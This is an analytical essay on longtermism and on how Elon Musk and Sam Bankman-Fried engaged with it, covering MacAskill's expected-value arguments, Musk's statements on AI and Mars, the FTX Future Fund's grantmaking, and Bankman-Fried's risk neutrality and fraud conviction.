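# Tech billionaires and longtermism: Elon Musk, Sam Bankman-Fried and the FTX Future Fund

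## What longtermism claims and why its advocates call it common sense

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority today. The philosopher William MacAskill, then an associate professor at Oxford, introduced it to a wide audience in August 2022 with a book, *What We Owe the Future*, and a New York Times essay adapted from it. The technology billionaire Elon Musk called the book a close match for his philosophy, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the billionaire founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was financing a Future Fund to put longtermism into practice. Critics called longtermism an ideology of the rich.

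It matters more which billionaires adopt longtermism if it is a new doctrine, with conclusions that most people have never considered, than if it is ordinary concern for future generations under a new name. Most people already share that ordinary concern, so a billionaire who endorses it reveals little. But someone with several billion dollars can act on the conclusions of a new doctrine without first persuading anybody else.

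### MacAskill's argument

In his newspaper essay *The Case for Longtermism*, MacAskill asks readers to imagine living every human life in order of birth, starting some 300,000 years ago. Reaching the present would take a hundred billion lives and about four trillion years. He then adds the lives still to come. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, about a million years, and world population falls to a tenth of its current size, 99.5 percent of this life would still lie ahead. Over a million years, a population of 800 million would live 800 trillion years in total, two hundred times as much as all humans so far. This figure depends on humanity surviving that long and doesn't measure how likely that is.

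The argument has three steps: future people count morally, there could be a great many of them, and people alive today can make their lives better. MacAskill illustrates the first step with a hiker who drops a bottle and leaves the shards on the path, where a child may later cut herself. He argues that it makes no moral difference whether this happens in a week, a decade or a century, since "harm is harm, whenever it occurs". Yet future people cannot vote or lobby, and politicians have little incentive to think about them.

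The million-year life supports the second step. MacAskill had the most trouble with the third, because he could not at first see what anyone could do for people so far in the future. He changed his mind as he read about events that might soon set the course of history permanently: a nuclear war, an engineered virus, or advanced AI that escapes human control or keeps a dictatorship in power forever. These are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He cites his colleague Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of such a catastrophe in the next century, and he lists ways to reduce the risk, including monitoring wastewater for new viruses and developing better protective equipment for essential workers.

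In the essay, MacAskill calls only the first step "common sense". He concedes that the other two, that we could affect the long-term future and that so much could be at stake, may seem "too wild to be true", as they once did to him. He attributes the wildness to the unusual time we live in, not to the moral premises. The world economy now doubles about every 19 years, and he thinks it cannot keep up that pace for even 10,000 years. He also denies that longtermism requires sacrificing the present. Giving up fossil fuels, for instance, would save millions of people now alive from dying of air pollution.

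MacAskill is bolder in the book. Plant (2023), a philosophy journal review titled *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, quotes him as calling the three premises simple and not particularly controversial, but adding that taking them seriously "amounts to a moral revolution". Plant objects that the premises do not support even the milder conclusion. Philosophers also matter, there could be many of them, and we can improve their lives, but nobody infers that helping them is a key moral priority. Showing that the future is a priority requires comparing it with other causes, which MacAskill does in his academic work.

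### Strong longtermism and expected value

The comparison leads to a more demanding view, strong longtermism, which makes the long-term future *the* key priority rather than *a* key priority. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) define this view for the most important decisions people face, such as how a society or a philanthropist should spend money and which career to choose. They hold that in those decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They take the far future to start a surprisingly long time from now, say in a hundred years. They expect that much of what society now prioritises would change if it adopted the view.

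Their reasoning relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1 percent chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3. It then applies the same calculation to the human population. Suppose humanity has only a 0.1 percent chance of surviving the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and that ten billion people live in each century. Survival would mean 100,000 trillion people over those ten million centuries, so the expected number of future people is a thousandth of that, or 100 trillion.

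A government with $4 billion to spend could buy bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, and so save a million people with near certainty. Or it could fund a project that lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is one chance in a hundred million. One hundred-millionth of 100 trillion is also a million, so the two options save the same expected number of lives. If the project lowers the risk by twice as much, it saves twice as many expected lives as the bednets, even though there are 99,999,998 chances in 100 million that it makes no difference to whether humanity survives.

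Whether real projects do this well is another matter. Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many lives, on average, $100 would save in several ways, for three different guesses at the expected number of future people:

| $100 spent on | 100 trillion future people | 1 million trillion | 1 trillion trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
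| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making advanced AI safe | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the lowest guess, bednets beat asteroid detection easily and pandemic prevention narrowly. Only AI safety beats bednets, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence on AI safety. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century is at least 0.1 percent and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least one in a hundred such catastrophes. They favour the highest guess, which depends on some chance that humans settle space or that conscious digital minds come to exist. Those scenarios contain so many lives that even a very small chance of them outweighs everything else in the sum.

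The results are also sensitive to more ordinary inputs. For an asteroid deflection system, Greaves and colleagues use an older estimate of the danger and get $400 per life saved. The asteroid figure in the table, which covers detection alone, works out at more than $3 million per life, assuming the same 100 trillion future people. The projects differ, but a gap of several thousandfold between two papers from the same year, both co-written by MacAskill, is a reason not to rely on any single number.

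### Familiar premises and unfamiliar conclusions

The idea that future people count is old. Bykvist, reviewing *What We Owe The Future*, finds it in UN and EU declarations and in the Swedish constitution, which commits public institutions to a good environment for "present and future generations". Indigenous cultures have held similar ideas for much longer, such as the Native American seventh generation principle (MIT Technology Review, *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more*, 2022). Longtermism's timescale is newer. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) observe in *Essays on Longtermism* that familiar calls for long-term thinking cover decades or perhaps a century, whereas longtermists ask how an action will affect the world thousands or even millions of years from now.

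The step from the broken bottle to the extinction sum is a bigger departure from common sense. Picking up the glass affects only whether the child on the path gets hurt, since she will exist either way. Most of the 100 trillion people in the sum will exist only if humanity survives. Counting them as lives saved means accepting that it is a loss when a good life never begins. Bykvist argues that this goes far beyond common-sense morality, which is about making things better or worse *for* somebody, and that nobody is worse off for never having existed. Kieran Setiya, in *The New Moral Mathematics*, likewise argues that MacAskill's moral revolution rests on contentious claims in population ethics, the branch of philosophy about how to value the creation of new people.

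Greaves and colleagues accept that the case for preventing extinction depends on such claims. Someone who cares about making lives good, but not about making more good lives, may not think extinction is so terrible. They answer that this person should still be a strong longtermist, because AI could affect how good future lives are as well as how many there are. The reply is fair, but it makes their case depend even more on AI, where the estimates are least reliable.

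Adding up value across present and future people is another departure from common sense. Bykvist notes that if our overall duty were to maximise expected long-term value, we should be willing to sacrifice a huge amount of the wellbeing of people alive now for a very small probability of an extremely good far future. MacAskill does not accept that duty. In the book he allows people to favour their family and friends, rules out violating rights for the greater good, and says that nobody has to bring more happy people into existence. He does not specify how much weight future people should get within those limits, only that we should do much more for them than we do now.

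The political scientist Rob Reich and his co-author Lorenzo Manuali take a less charitable view of this restraint in *The Long, Long, Long Run*. They point out that MacAskill mentions strong longtermism only in an appendix to the book, and that in a 2019 forum post he had preferred the milder definition partly because most people would find it attractive. They also quote a 2019 draft of the strong longtermism paper, in which he and Greaves wrote that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers". MacAskill and Greaves later cut the passage, which he told a reporter they feared was misleading. Reich and Manuali conclude that branding drove the book. Their evidence shows that MacAskill chose his definition with an audience in mind, but not that he holds the milder view insincerely, since anyone who thinks the long-term future is the top priority also thinks it is a key one. The two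 views are far apart in practice, which a reader of the book alone could miss. A longtermist can fund bednets and AI safety side by side, while a strong longtermist needs some reason to think that bednets are also among the best things for the far future.

Other critics complain that the practical advice is hardly new. Plant observes that we already have reason to care about pandemics, wars and AI, and *The Case for Shorttermism*, a reply to the New York Times essay, questions whether saving the world requires concern for the unborn. If Ord's one-in-six estimate is anywhere near right, people who care only about themselves and their children should want the risk reduced. So if longtermism changes anything, it is mostly how much to spend on these dangers and what to give up to pay for it.

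### Effective altruism and the very rich

MacAskill came to longtermism through effective altruism, a movement he helped found that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to help others as much as possible. Many longtermists belong to it, though not all its members are longtermists. *Book Review*, an essay on MacAskill's book, traces the movement to the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a drowning child. If you would ruin an expensive suit to pull a child out of the water, perhaps you should also give the price of the suit to save a child in a poor country. Effective altruists went on to ask which charity saves the most lives for the money, and bednets became their standard answer. GiveWell, a charity evaluator associated with the movement, calculates that in 2021 it directed over $187 million to malaria nets and medication, saving more than 36,000 lives.

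They applied the same test to careers. Earning to give means taking highly paid work, in finance or technology for example, to donate much of the income. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What's Effective Altruism* notes that many donors in the movement are not billionaires, and that some groups within it practise a secular form of tithing. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded, estimated that donors committed $46 billion to effective altruist causes between 2015 and 2021.

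Effective altruism appealed to the very rich partly because it was convenient. David Callahan, who edits the publication Inside Philanthropy, told MIT Technology Review that it offered "an off-the-shelf methodology" for a sophisticated, data-driven funder. Earning to give also supplied a moral purpose for making the money. And a view that ranks causes by scale suits people who can fund large projects. The estimates above are based on spending $1 billion on AI safety, $20 billion on asteroid deflection and $250 billion on strengthening health systems against pandemics. A billionaire can hope to start a project like these, to which an ordinary donor could add only a little. Plant suspects some wishful thinking, since people would like to believe that they can alter the course of history. A billionaire has better grounds than most for that belief, but little way of checking it. A donor to a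 bednet charity can ask for an estimate of deaths averted, but nobody can count the people saved from a catastrophe that might never have happened.

It is therefore hard to interpret a rich person's support for longtermism without knowing what the support consisted of. For both Musk and Bankman-Fried, we need to ask what he said and whether it went beyond the mild claim that future people matter, what he actually paid for or did, and whether he would have had enough reason to do it without longtermism. A grant for pandemic preparedness, for example, might equally come from a strong longtermist or from a donor who cares only about people alive today.

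## Elon Musk's endorsement and how far his views match it

On 2 August 2022, two weeks before *What We Owe the Future* came out, Musk (2022) tweeted: "Worth reading. This is a close match for my philosophy." He was replying to an April tweet in which MacAskill announced pre-orders for the book and called improving the long-run future "a key moral priority". MacAskill did not call it the key priority, so Musk was endorsing the milder version of longtermism. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* calls the endorsement "typically self-regarding", and Musk does praise the book for agreeing with him and gives no sign that it changed his mind.

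In the same year, according to a 2025 feature in the Deccan Herald, Musk reposted a link to a more extreme text, a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with the comment "Likely the most important paper ever written". Bostrom had estimated that every second of delay in colonising our region of the universe means the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. Strong longtermism relies on numbers of that size, so it is unclear from Musk's tweets which version he holds.

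### Early money and the Twitter texts

According to an October 2022 New York Times article archived by News Sniffer, Musk and MacAskill met at an effective altruism conference in 2015, but Musk never officially joined the movement. Around that time Musk gave about $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which works on the dangers of powerful technologies. The institute passed some of the money to Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. Of everything Musk has paid for, this donation is the closest to what a longtermist would recommend, though it is tiny compared with the $44 billion he offered for Twitter in 2022.

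MacAskill tried to find Musk a partner for buying Twitter. *Elon Musk seems to have ghosted an offer* (Bove, 2022) describes his text messages to Musk, which became public that September during Twitter's lawsuit to hold Musk to the deal. On 29 March MacAskill wrote that his "colleague" Bankman-Fried had long been interested in buying Twitter and "making it better for the world". Musk replied, "Does he have huge amounts of money?" MacAskill put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion and said he could easily contribute $1 billion to $3 billion, possibly as much as $8 billion, and perhaps up to $15 billion with outside financing. "That's a start," Musk answered. When Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, whose fraud had not yet come to light, MacAskill said he did and cited the aim of "making the long-term future of humanity go well".

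Nothing came of it. A banker at Morgan Stanley recommended Bankman-Fried again in April, and Musk agreed to meet him as long as he could avoid "a laborious blockchain debate", but he doubted that Bankman-Fried had even $3 billion in available cash. On 5 May he texted Bankman-Fried, "Sorry, who is sending this message?" Axios' *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried's flirtation with Elon Musk and Twitter* reports that the two men had spoken by phone and that Bankman-Fried then backed out, although Musk's text looked like a brush-off.

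In the messages Bove describes, Musk asks about money and never about philosophy. It was MacAskill who cited a commitment to the long-term future as a reason to trust a business partner. He told the New York Times that he talks to very rich people so that they will "not buy yachts" and will instead spend the money on pandemic preparedness, AI safety, bednets and animal welfare. That aim doesn't explain the Twitter offer, which might have put a third of Bankman-Fried's fortune into a social network. Some effective altruists later objected that their movement had no expertise in running one.

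### Danger from AI

Musk's views on AI are the closest to the book's. In 2023 he described AI far smarter than any human as an existential risk and "potentially the most pressing one". At a conference in Riyadh in October 2024, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). The one-in-six estimate that MacAskill cites falls in the same range, but it covers all existential catastrophes over a century. Musk didn't give a time period or define "bad".

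In the book, MacAskill also warns that advanced AI could make one set of values permanent. He thinks it is good that people still hold competing visions of a good society, according to Earthbound Report's review (2022). In February 2025, Musk said that the "biggest existential danger to humanity" was programming the "woke mind virus", his name for progressive ideas, into AI. His fear that the wrong side will win is narrower than MacAskill's fear that any side, including Musk's, could win permanently.

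In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Musk responded on 12 September with "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). He also wrote that he had been "sounding the alarm on AI for a long time" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). He then clarified that he agreed with Amodei about the danger but did not accept the whole plan for slowing down and regulating AI, according to a Chinese news report (澎湃新闻, 2026, *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾*).

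Musk proposes that competing labs test each other's models before release. Ruberry (2026), in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*, notes that Musk would include the top Chinese companies. Government would step in only as a last resort, a position Quiroz-Gutierrez reports Musk had already taken in July, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. Musk argues that officials lack the technical knowledge to judge a model, while competitors have an incentive to keep one another honest. Competitors do have a reason to expose each other's flaws, but little reason to expose a flaw that all their models share.

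At the same time, Musk mocked companies that warn of a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity and then ask investors how many shares they would like. The criticism also applies to him. His rocket company, SpaceX, sold shares to the public in June 2026, which briefly made him the world's first trillionaire. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, writes that much of SpaceX's pitch to investors depended on the claim that the industry is about to create AI that surpasses human intellect. Musk also founded an AI company, xAI. Someone who expects others to build dangerous AI anyway could have good reason to run a safer lab, but the companies Musk mocked could use the same defence.

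### Mars, birth rates and the climate

Musk calls a colony on Mars "life insurance of life collectively". He wants it to be self-sufficient before nuclear war, a meteor or slow decline ends civilisation on Earth. In a 2017 email to a Tesla lawyer about his pay package, later valued at $55.8 billion, he said he wanted the money for "minimizing existential risk by putting the money toward Mars". This resembles earning to give, except that the money would go to his own project.

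He talks about his other companies in a similar way. An article in The Conversation comparing Musk's record with effective altruism notes that he treats self-driving cars as a moral imperative because they could save lives, and that he has suggested negative press coverage of them kills people. For Musk, building the companies is a way of doing good. Max Tegmark, the physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, accepts this and says that Musk uses what he earns today for "making the long-term future good". Tegmark is not a neutral source, because his institute received $10 million from Musk.

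An effective altruist would ask whether the same money could do more good elsewhere. The Conversation points out that better public transport and safety laws also save lives on the road, without enriching Musk. Mars is a harder case because longtermists attach enormous value to humanity's chance of settling space. Greaves and MacAskill's highest estimate of the future population depends partly on it. But a colony would protect people only from disasters that stay on Earth, such as an asteroid impact. A hostile AI might be able to follow them to Mars. The measures that MacAskill recommends in his newspaper essay, such as monitoring wastewater for new viruses, would also help people now, before there is a self-sufficient city on another planet. Even Robert Zubrin, the president of the Mars Society, calls Musk's colonisation plan "nuts". The political scientist Daniel Deudney fears that a race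 to settle space could produce an interplanetary tyranny, which is close to the permanent dictatorship that MacAskill wants to prevent.

Musk and MacAskill both see value in having more children, but they disagree about how much birth rates matter. Musk, who had 13 children at the time of the Deccan Herald feature, tweeted in 2022 that population collapse was "a much bigger risk to civilization than global warming". In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), an interview by the economist Tyler Cowen, MacAskill complains that people who object to a child's carbon footprint look at "one side of the ledger". Children may also grow up to invent things, and their own happy lives count for something. He seems content with subsidies for births, but he says a very successful fertility programme might add 10 percent to the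 world's population, or roughly a billion people, while extinction would mean the loss of trillions upon trillions of lives. For him, the number of people alive today matters mostly for its effect on the long run.

Musk may be right that population decline is a greater threat than climate change, but his tweet also leaves out any estimate of either danger. His company Tesla fits MacAskill's book better than the tweet does, because it has done a good deal to promote electric cars, and MacAskill supports giving up fossil fuels for the sake of people alive today as well as future generations.

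### Moral caution and the poor

Cowen also offered MacAskill a hypothetical bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the world and its future and a 49 percent chance of destroying everything. The expected value is 1.02 times what we have now, so anyone who went by expected value alone would accept. MacAskill said he would need considerably better odds, because he gives weight to several moral views and looks for a compromise between them.

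Musk seems more comfortable with such odds. In 2025 he told Senator Ted Cruz that there was a 20 percent chance of killer robots annihilating humanity and an 80 percent chance of "extreme prosperity for all". He is developing humanoid robots and AI. If others would build them anyway, staying out would not remove the risk, so his choice differs somewhat from accepting Cowen's bet. But he would still need to show that his companies make the bad outcome less likely and do not simply speed up the race.

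He also uses the language of survival freely. While campaigning in a Wisconsin court election in 2025, he told supporters that it might affect "the entire destiny of humanity". The Deccan Herald feature concludes that if Musk is fighting a threat, "it is, by definition, existential". A state court election is very unlikely to be an existential risk in MacAskill's sense.

Musk's record on global poverty is mixed at first and then much worse. In 2021 the head of the UN World Food Programme asked him and Jeff Bezos for $6 billion. Musk said he would give the money if the UN could prove that it would end world hunger. The programme replied that the money would not end world hunger but could save 42 million people from starvation, and supplied a plan. That is about $143 a person, nearly thirty times less than the roughly $4,000 it costs to save a life with bednets. An effective altruist would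 have had doubts about the figure too. But Musk then gave a similar amount to his own foundation with little explanation, and he does not appear to have given anything to the programme.

In early 2025 Musk ran the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. He boasted that he and his staff had "spent the weekend feeding USAID into the wood chipper", referring to the US Agency for International Development, which delivers American aid to poor countries. On 28 February the podcaster Joe Rogan released an interview in which Musk complained of "civilizational suicidal empathy". Wolf reports in *Elon Musk wants to save Western civilization from empathy* that Musk's example was California's decision to extend public health insurance to undocumented immigrants. Musk said that "you should care about other people", but he called empathy the "fundamental weakness"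 of Western civilisation and said that others exploit it.

Effective altruists also distrust empathy as a guide to giving, since people feel it more readily for a neighbour than for a stranger overseas. They respond by giving the stranger equal weight. MacAskill's broken-bottle example extends that equality to a child born a century from now. Musk, by contrast, treats concern for outsiders as a danger to his own civilisation.

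### Does his conduct follow from longtermism?

Critics see Musk's conduct as a sign of where the doctrine leads. Interviewed by Menhard in *An odd and peculiar ideology*, the philosopher Émile Torres considers longtermism dangerous and describes it as the central school of thought of tech figures such as Musk. The Deccan Herald feature argues that if Mars is humanity's insurance policy, one can see why Musk would dismantle programmes for the world's poor. It adds that SpaceX received $5.9 billion in government contracts two months later.

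MacAskill rejects this in an email quoted in the same feature: "Longtermism isn't about ignoring present-day suffering in favor of speculative futures." He added that safeguarding the future means "maintaining the international cooperation needed to address global risks", and that Musk was dismantling the institutions that make it possible. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, said that anyone at all altruistic would have paid more attention to the hundreds of millions of people affected by the cuts.

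Some effective altruists wanted their movement to go further and disown Musk. One supporter argued online that the attack on USAID was by itself incompatible with the movement's ethics, and that its leaders had already been too slow to react to Bankman-Fried. He first demanded that they return any money from Musk, then withdrew the demand as impractical. Others replied that the movement has no single leader who could expel anyone, that Musk's ties to it were old and loose, and that publicly denouncing him would alienate people in government and Silicon Valley whom effective altruists need to persuade. One added that an effective altruist can doubt the value of foreign aid. Bostrom doubts that Musk follows "any one particular school of thought", which makes it hard to blame any one school for his actions.

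MacAskill's answer works well for the milder view, which treats the long-term future as one key priority among several. On that view, saving lives today is still a priority too, and the cuts need a justification that Musk's remarks about empathy don't provide. Strong longtermism protects the poor less. By the arithmetic of the bednet example, a strong longtermist could accept a $4 billion aid cut if the money went to a project that lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in a hundred million.

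Musk has not made a case of that kind. By the spring of 2025 his department had claimed $165 billion in savings across the government, against a target of $2 trillion, and he presented this as progress against waste and fraud. His claim that empathy is destroying Western civilisation does concern the long run, but he gave no estimate of how much foreign aid adds to the danger. Even someone who thinks Mars is the best available insurance would have to show that the aid cuts helped to pay for the SpaceX contracts. The cuts may also have made the long-term future worse. If aid helps poor countries catch outbreaks early, for example, removing it raises the risk of a pandemic. A strong longtermist would then have good reason to oppose the cuts, though much more because of the pandemic risk than because of the people who lost their aid.

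## Sam Bankman-Fried and the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried hired longtermists to give his money away, whereas Musk endorsed longtermism and went on building his own companies. Bankman-Fried took up earning to give as a physics student at MIT, after MacAskill invited him to lunch before a talk, and went to work for the trading firm Jane Street. He left in 2017 and founded the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research, then founded the exchange FTX in 2019. By early 2022, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, he had tens of billions of dollars and planned to give almost all of it away.

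### The plan and the staff

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 as part of the FTX Foundation. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and, if it found enough good projects, as much as $1 billion. Most of the foundation's money came from Bankman-Fried, with major contributions from his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. Nick Beckstead ran the fund. He had spent many years at Open Philanthropy, another large funder of effective altruist causes. His team was Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill.

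The Future Fund team's main goal for 2022 was to find out which methods of giving could handle far larger sums later. They wanted projects that might one day spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, in areas such as AI safety, catastrophic biological risks, better institutions, economic growth and relations between great powers. One reader of the launch announcement was surprised to see economic growth on the list, since effective altruists usually prefer to work on specific risks. The team replied that they were more interested in neglected existential risks, but that growth also looked good from a longtermist point of view.

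### Three ways of giving money away

The FTX Future Fund's most unusual method was regranting, in which it gave outside individuals budgets from which to recommend grants. The fund reasoned that large funders often miss opportunities that people in a given field or network know about. A regrantor found a project, dealt with the applicant and submitted a recommendation. Staff then screened it, mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually answered within 72 hours. The programme began with 21 regrantors and had more than 100 by April. Their budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars.

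The fund paid regrantors according to the quality and volume of their grants. Paying for volume encourages spending, and the quality of grants meant to improve the long-term future is hard to judge within six months. The fund also kept the list of regrantors private. Supporters argued that publicity would expose regrantors to flattery and to applications written to please them, but secrecy made it harder for outsiders to know whom to approach.

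Outsiders could instead answer an open call, which lasted three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications. The fund accepted 69 of them, about 4 percent. The staff also chose some projects directly. By June 2022 the three methods had produced these results:

| Method | Grants and investments | Total | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $390,000 |
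| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |
| All | 262 | about $132 million | $504,000 |

At the launch, the staff had called their initial strategies "highly decentralized", but 55 percent of the money went out through the least decentralised method, in 25 decisions by a handful of people. The staff did not regard those grants as part of the experiment, and they had set aside over $100 million for regranting, most of which was still unspent. They also expected that the best staff-led projects would mostly have found money elsewhere. If so, the fund's largest stream of spending made less difference than its size suggests.

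### What the money was for

The largest share, $34 million, went to effective altruism itself. Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe received $30 million, and AI received $20 million. These proportions do not follow Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, which strongly favour AI safety. Bankman-Fried told Wiblin that AI might be the most important cause but he doubted many specific approaches to it. He also thought it was "more of a thinking thing than a money thing", unless safety came to depend on buying huge amounts of computing power. Of the fund's 76 AI grants, 60 came through regrantors and only one from the staff.

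Much of the spending would look ordinary to an outsider. After Covid, people could want better pandemic defences without being longtermists. Before the fund existed, Bankman-Fried was already giving to Guarding Against Pandemics, which lobbied Washington for more spending on preparedness and in which his brother was closely involved. The fund's $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, is also easy to understand. A reader later noticed that the grant was no longer listed on the fund's website.

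Longview Philanthropy was to pass one grant on to work on nuclear weapons policy and global priorities research, the academic study of how to do the most good. Conventional foundations also support work on nuclear weapons policy, but few donors outside effective altruism would pay for global priorities research. Even fewer would pay for work on space governance or "values and reflective processes". The fund made seven grants in the first category and thirteen in the second, but together they received only about 3 percent of the money.

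The $34 million for effective altruism is harder to justify to an outsider than any of this. A longtermist can argue that recruiting someone who spends a career preventing catastrophes does more good than funding a single project. Anyone who doubts that will see a movement spending a donor's money on its own growth, and the disagreement can't be settled quickly.

Bankman-Fried was fairly clear in conversation about how strong his longtermism was, which can't be judged from the grants alone. He told Wiblin that the longtermist part of his giving was the most important. He was a vegan and cared about factory farming, and he wanted to keep giving something to present-day causes, partly to show that real good was possible and partly to keep himself honest. But he thought people who gave 60 percent of their donations to such causes, when 10 percent would do, were sacrificing too much expected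 value. This view is close to strong longtermism and goes well beyond anything Musk said about the book.

### Risk neutrality and the repeated bet

Bankman-Fried also wanted to make grants quickly. He told Wiblin that if a grant looked good after 48 seconds of thought, and twelve more hours of research would leave the decision unchanged 98 percent of the time, the fund should just make the grant. He was comfortable knowing that some grants would look foolish in retrospect.

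This attitude came from risk neutrality, which means choosing by expected value alone, with no extra weight on avoiding the worst outcomes. Most people sensibly avoid large gambles with their own money, because losing a fortune would hurt them much more than gaining a second one would help. Bankman-Fried argued that a donor is in a different position, since the world has so many problems that the next billion can do about as much good as the last. He guessed that this held for at least $100 billion. When Wiblin suggested that an altruist might reasonably stake $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing, Bankman-Fried answered, "Completely agree." He had founded FTX with the same attitude to risk, giving it a 20 percent chance of success when everyone else at the company was more pessimistic.

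The argument depends heavily on his assumption about how much good the next billion would do. Suppose the second $10 billion would do 80 percent as much good as the first, because the best projects already have their money. Winning the bet would then produce 1.8 times as much good as not betting. An even bet would produce on average only 0.9 times as much, so he would need at least a 56 percent chance of winning to justify it. One of Wiblin's listeners also estimated that Bankman-Fried held perhaps a third of all the money committed to effective altruism, so his losses would have been far too large for other donors to make up easily.

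Bankman-Fried was willing to apply the same principle to the whole world. In January 2022, Cowen asked him whether a strict utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, should be risk-neutral about social welfare (*Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, 2022). "Yes, that I feel very strongly about," Bankman-Fried said. Cowen then offered him a 51–49 bet on doubling or destroying the world, the same bet Cowen later put to MacAskill, and asked whether he would keep playing.

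Bankman-Fried did not refuse to keep playing, but he made several qualifications. He said the second Earth would have to be in a separate universe, because otherwise people might eventually have settled it anyway. He wondered how anybody could know that the bet was really as described, but agreed to treat it as a "pure hypothetical". Later in the interview he admitted that expected value stops working properly once infinite amounts of happiness are possible.

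One loss ends the game, so the chance that anything is left after *n* rounds is 0.51 to the power of *n*. If anything is left, it has doubled *n* times.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Size if it survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After ten rounds the expected value is 22 percent higher than at the start, but there is about one chance in 840 that anybody is still alive. Each further round raises the expected value by another 2 percent, so a risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop, even though continuing makes destruction almost certain. Cowen compared this to the St Petersburg paradox, an old puzzle about a game with infinite expected value that hardly anyone would pay much to play. He asked whether it would lead Bankman-Fried into nonexistence.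 "Not necessarily," Bankman-Fried replied, since it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence."

MacAskill turned down even one round at these odds, so a longtermist need not be risk-neutral. The bet also differs from the calculations longtermists use to defend spending on extinction risk. In the bednet example, a government that funds the long shot will almost certainly waste $4 billion, whereas a player who keeps going in Cowen's game will almost certainly destroy the world. Someone can therefore accept a small chance of doing enormous good and still refuse to play Cowen's game.

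Rejecting the repeated bet also doesn't mean giving up on expected value. In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Constantin still wants to use probabilities and take calculated risks. She also mentions Vipul Naik's broader complaint that effective altruists put too much effort into encouraging young people to take risks such as starting companies.

Bankman-Fried's approach also had a more practical problem. He told Wiblin that the best strategy for doing good will probably achieve nothing, and that the movement should almost celebrate people who try it and fail. That may be good advice for someone choosing a career or running for the Senate, but a company that holds other people's deposits can lose their money, which is much worse than achieving nothing.

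### Collapse and conviction

FTX collapsed in November 2022. Bankman-Fried had secretly diverted billions of dollars of its customers' money. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, less than nine months after its launch. In their letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had funded their work. They expected the fund to be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Grantees who had already been paid could not be sure whose money they had received.

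At the trial in 2023, Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and did not think that rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" worked within that framework. The jury convicted him, and in March 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. That month Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024) reprinted his exchange with Cowen about the bet.

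A federal appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026). The judges were unanimous and called the evidence against him "conservatively stated, robust" (Hoffman, *Sam Bankman-Fried's Pardon Desperation Deepens as Second Circuit Denies Appeal*, 2026). In September he appealed to the Supreme Court (Slashdot, *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction*, 2026, citing CNN).

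### Did longtermism license the fraud?

Bankman-Fried may have been sincere in everything he said, and his reasoning may have led him to commit fraud. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest guess about the future population, $1 billion spent on AI safety would save a billion lives on average. Somebody who trusted that figure and accepted no rule against stealing could conclude that the customers' savings hardly mattered in comparison. Ellison's testimony suggests that Bankman-Fried did reject such rules, at least in theory.

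MacAskill replies that the doctrine forbids such means. In *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the collapse, he had already ruled out violating people's rights for the greater good. He also signed the resignation letter, which condemns any deception by FTX's leaders "in the strongest possible terms" and says that doing good requires honesty and integrity.

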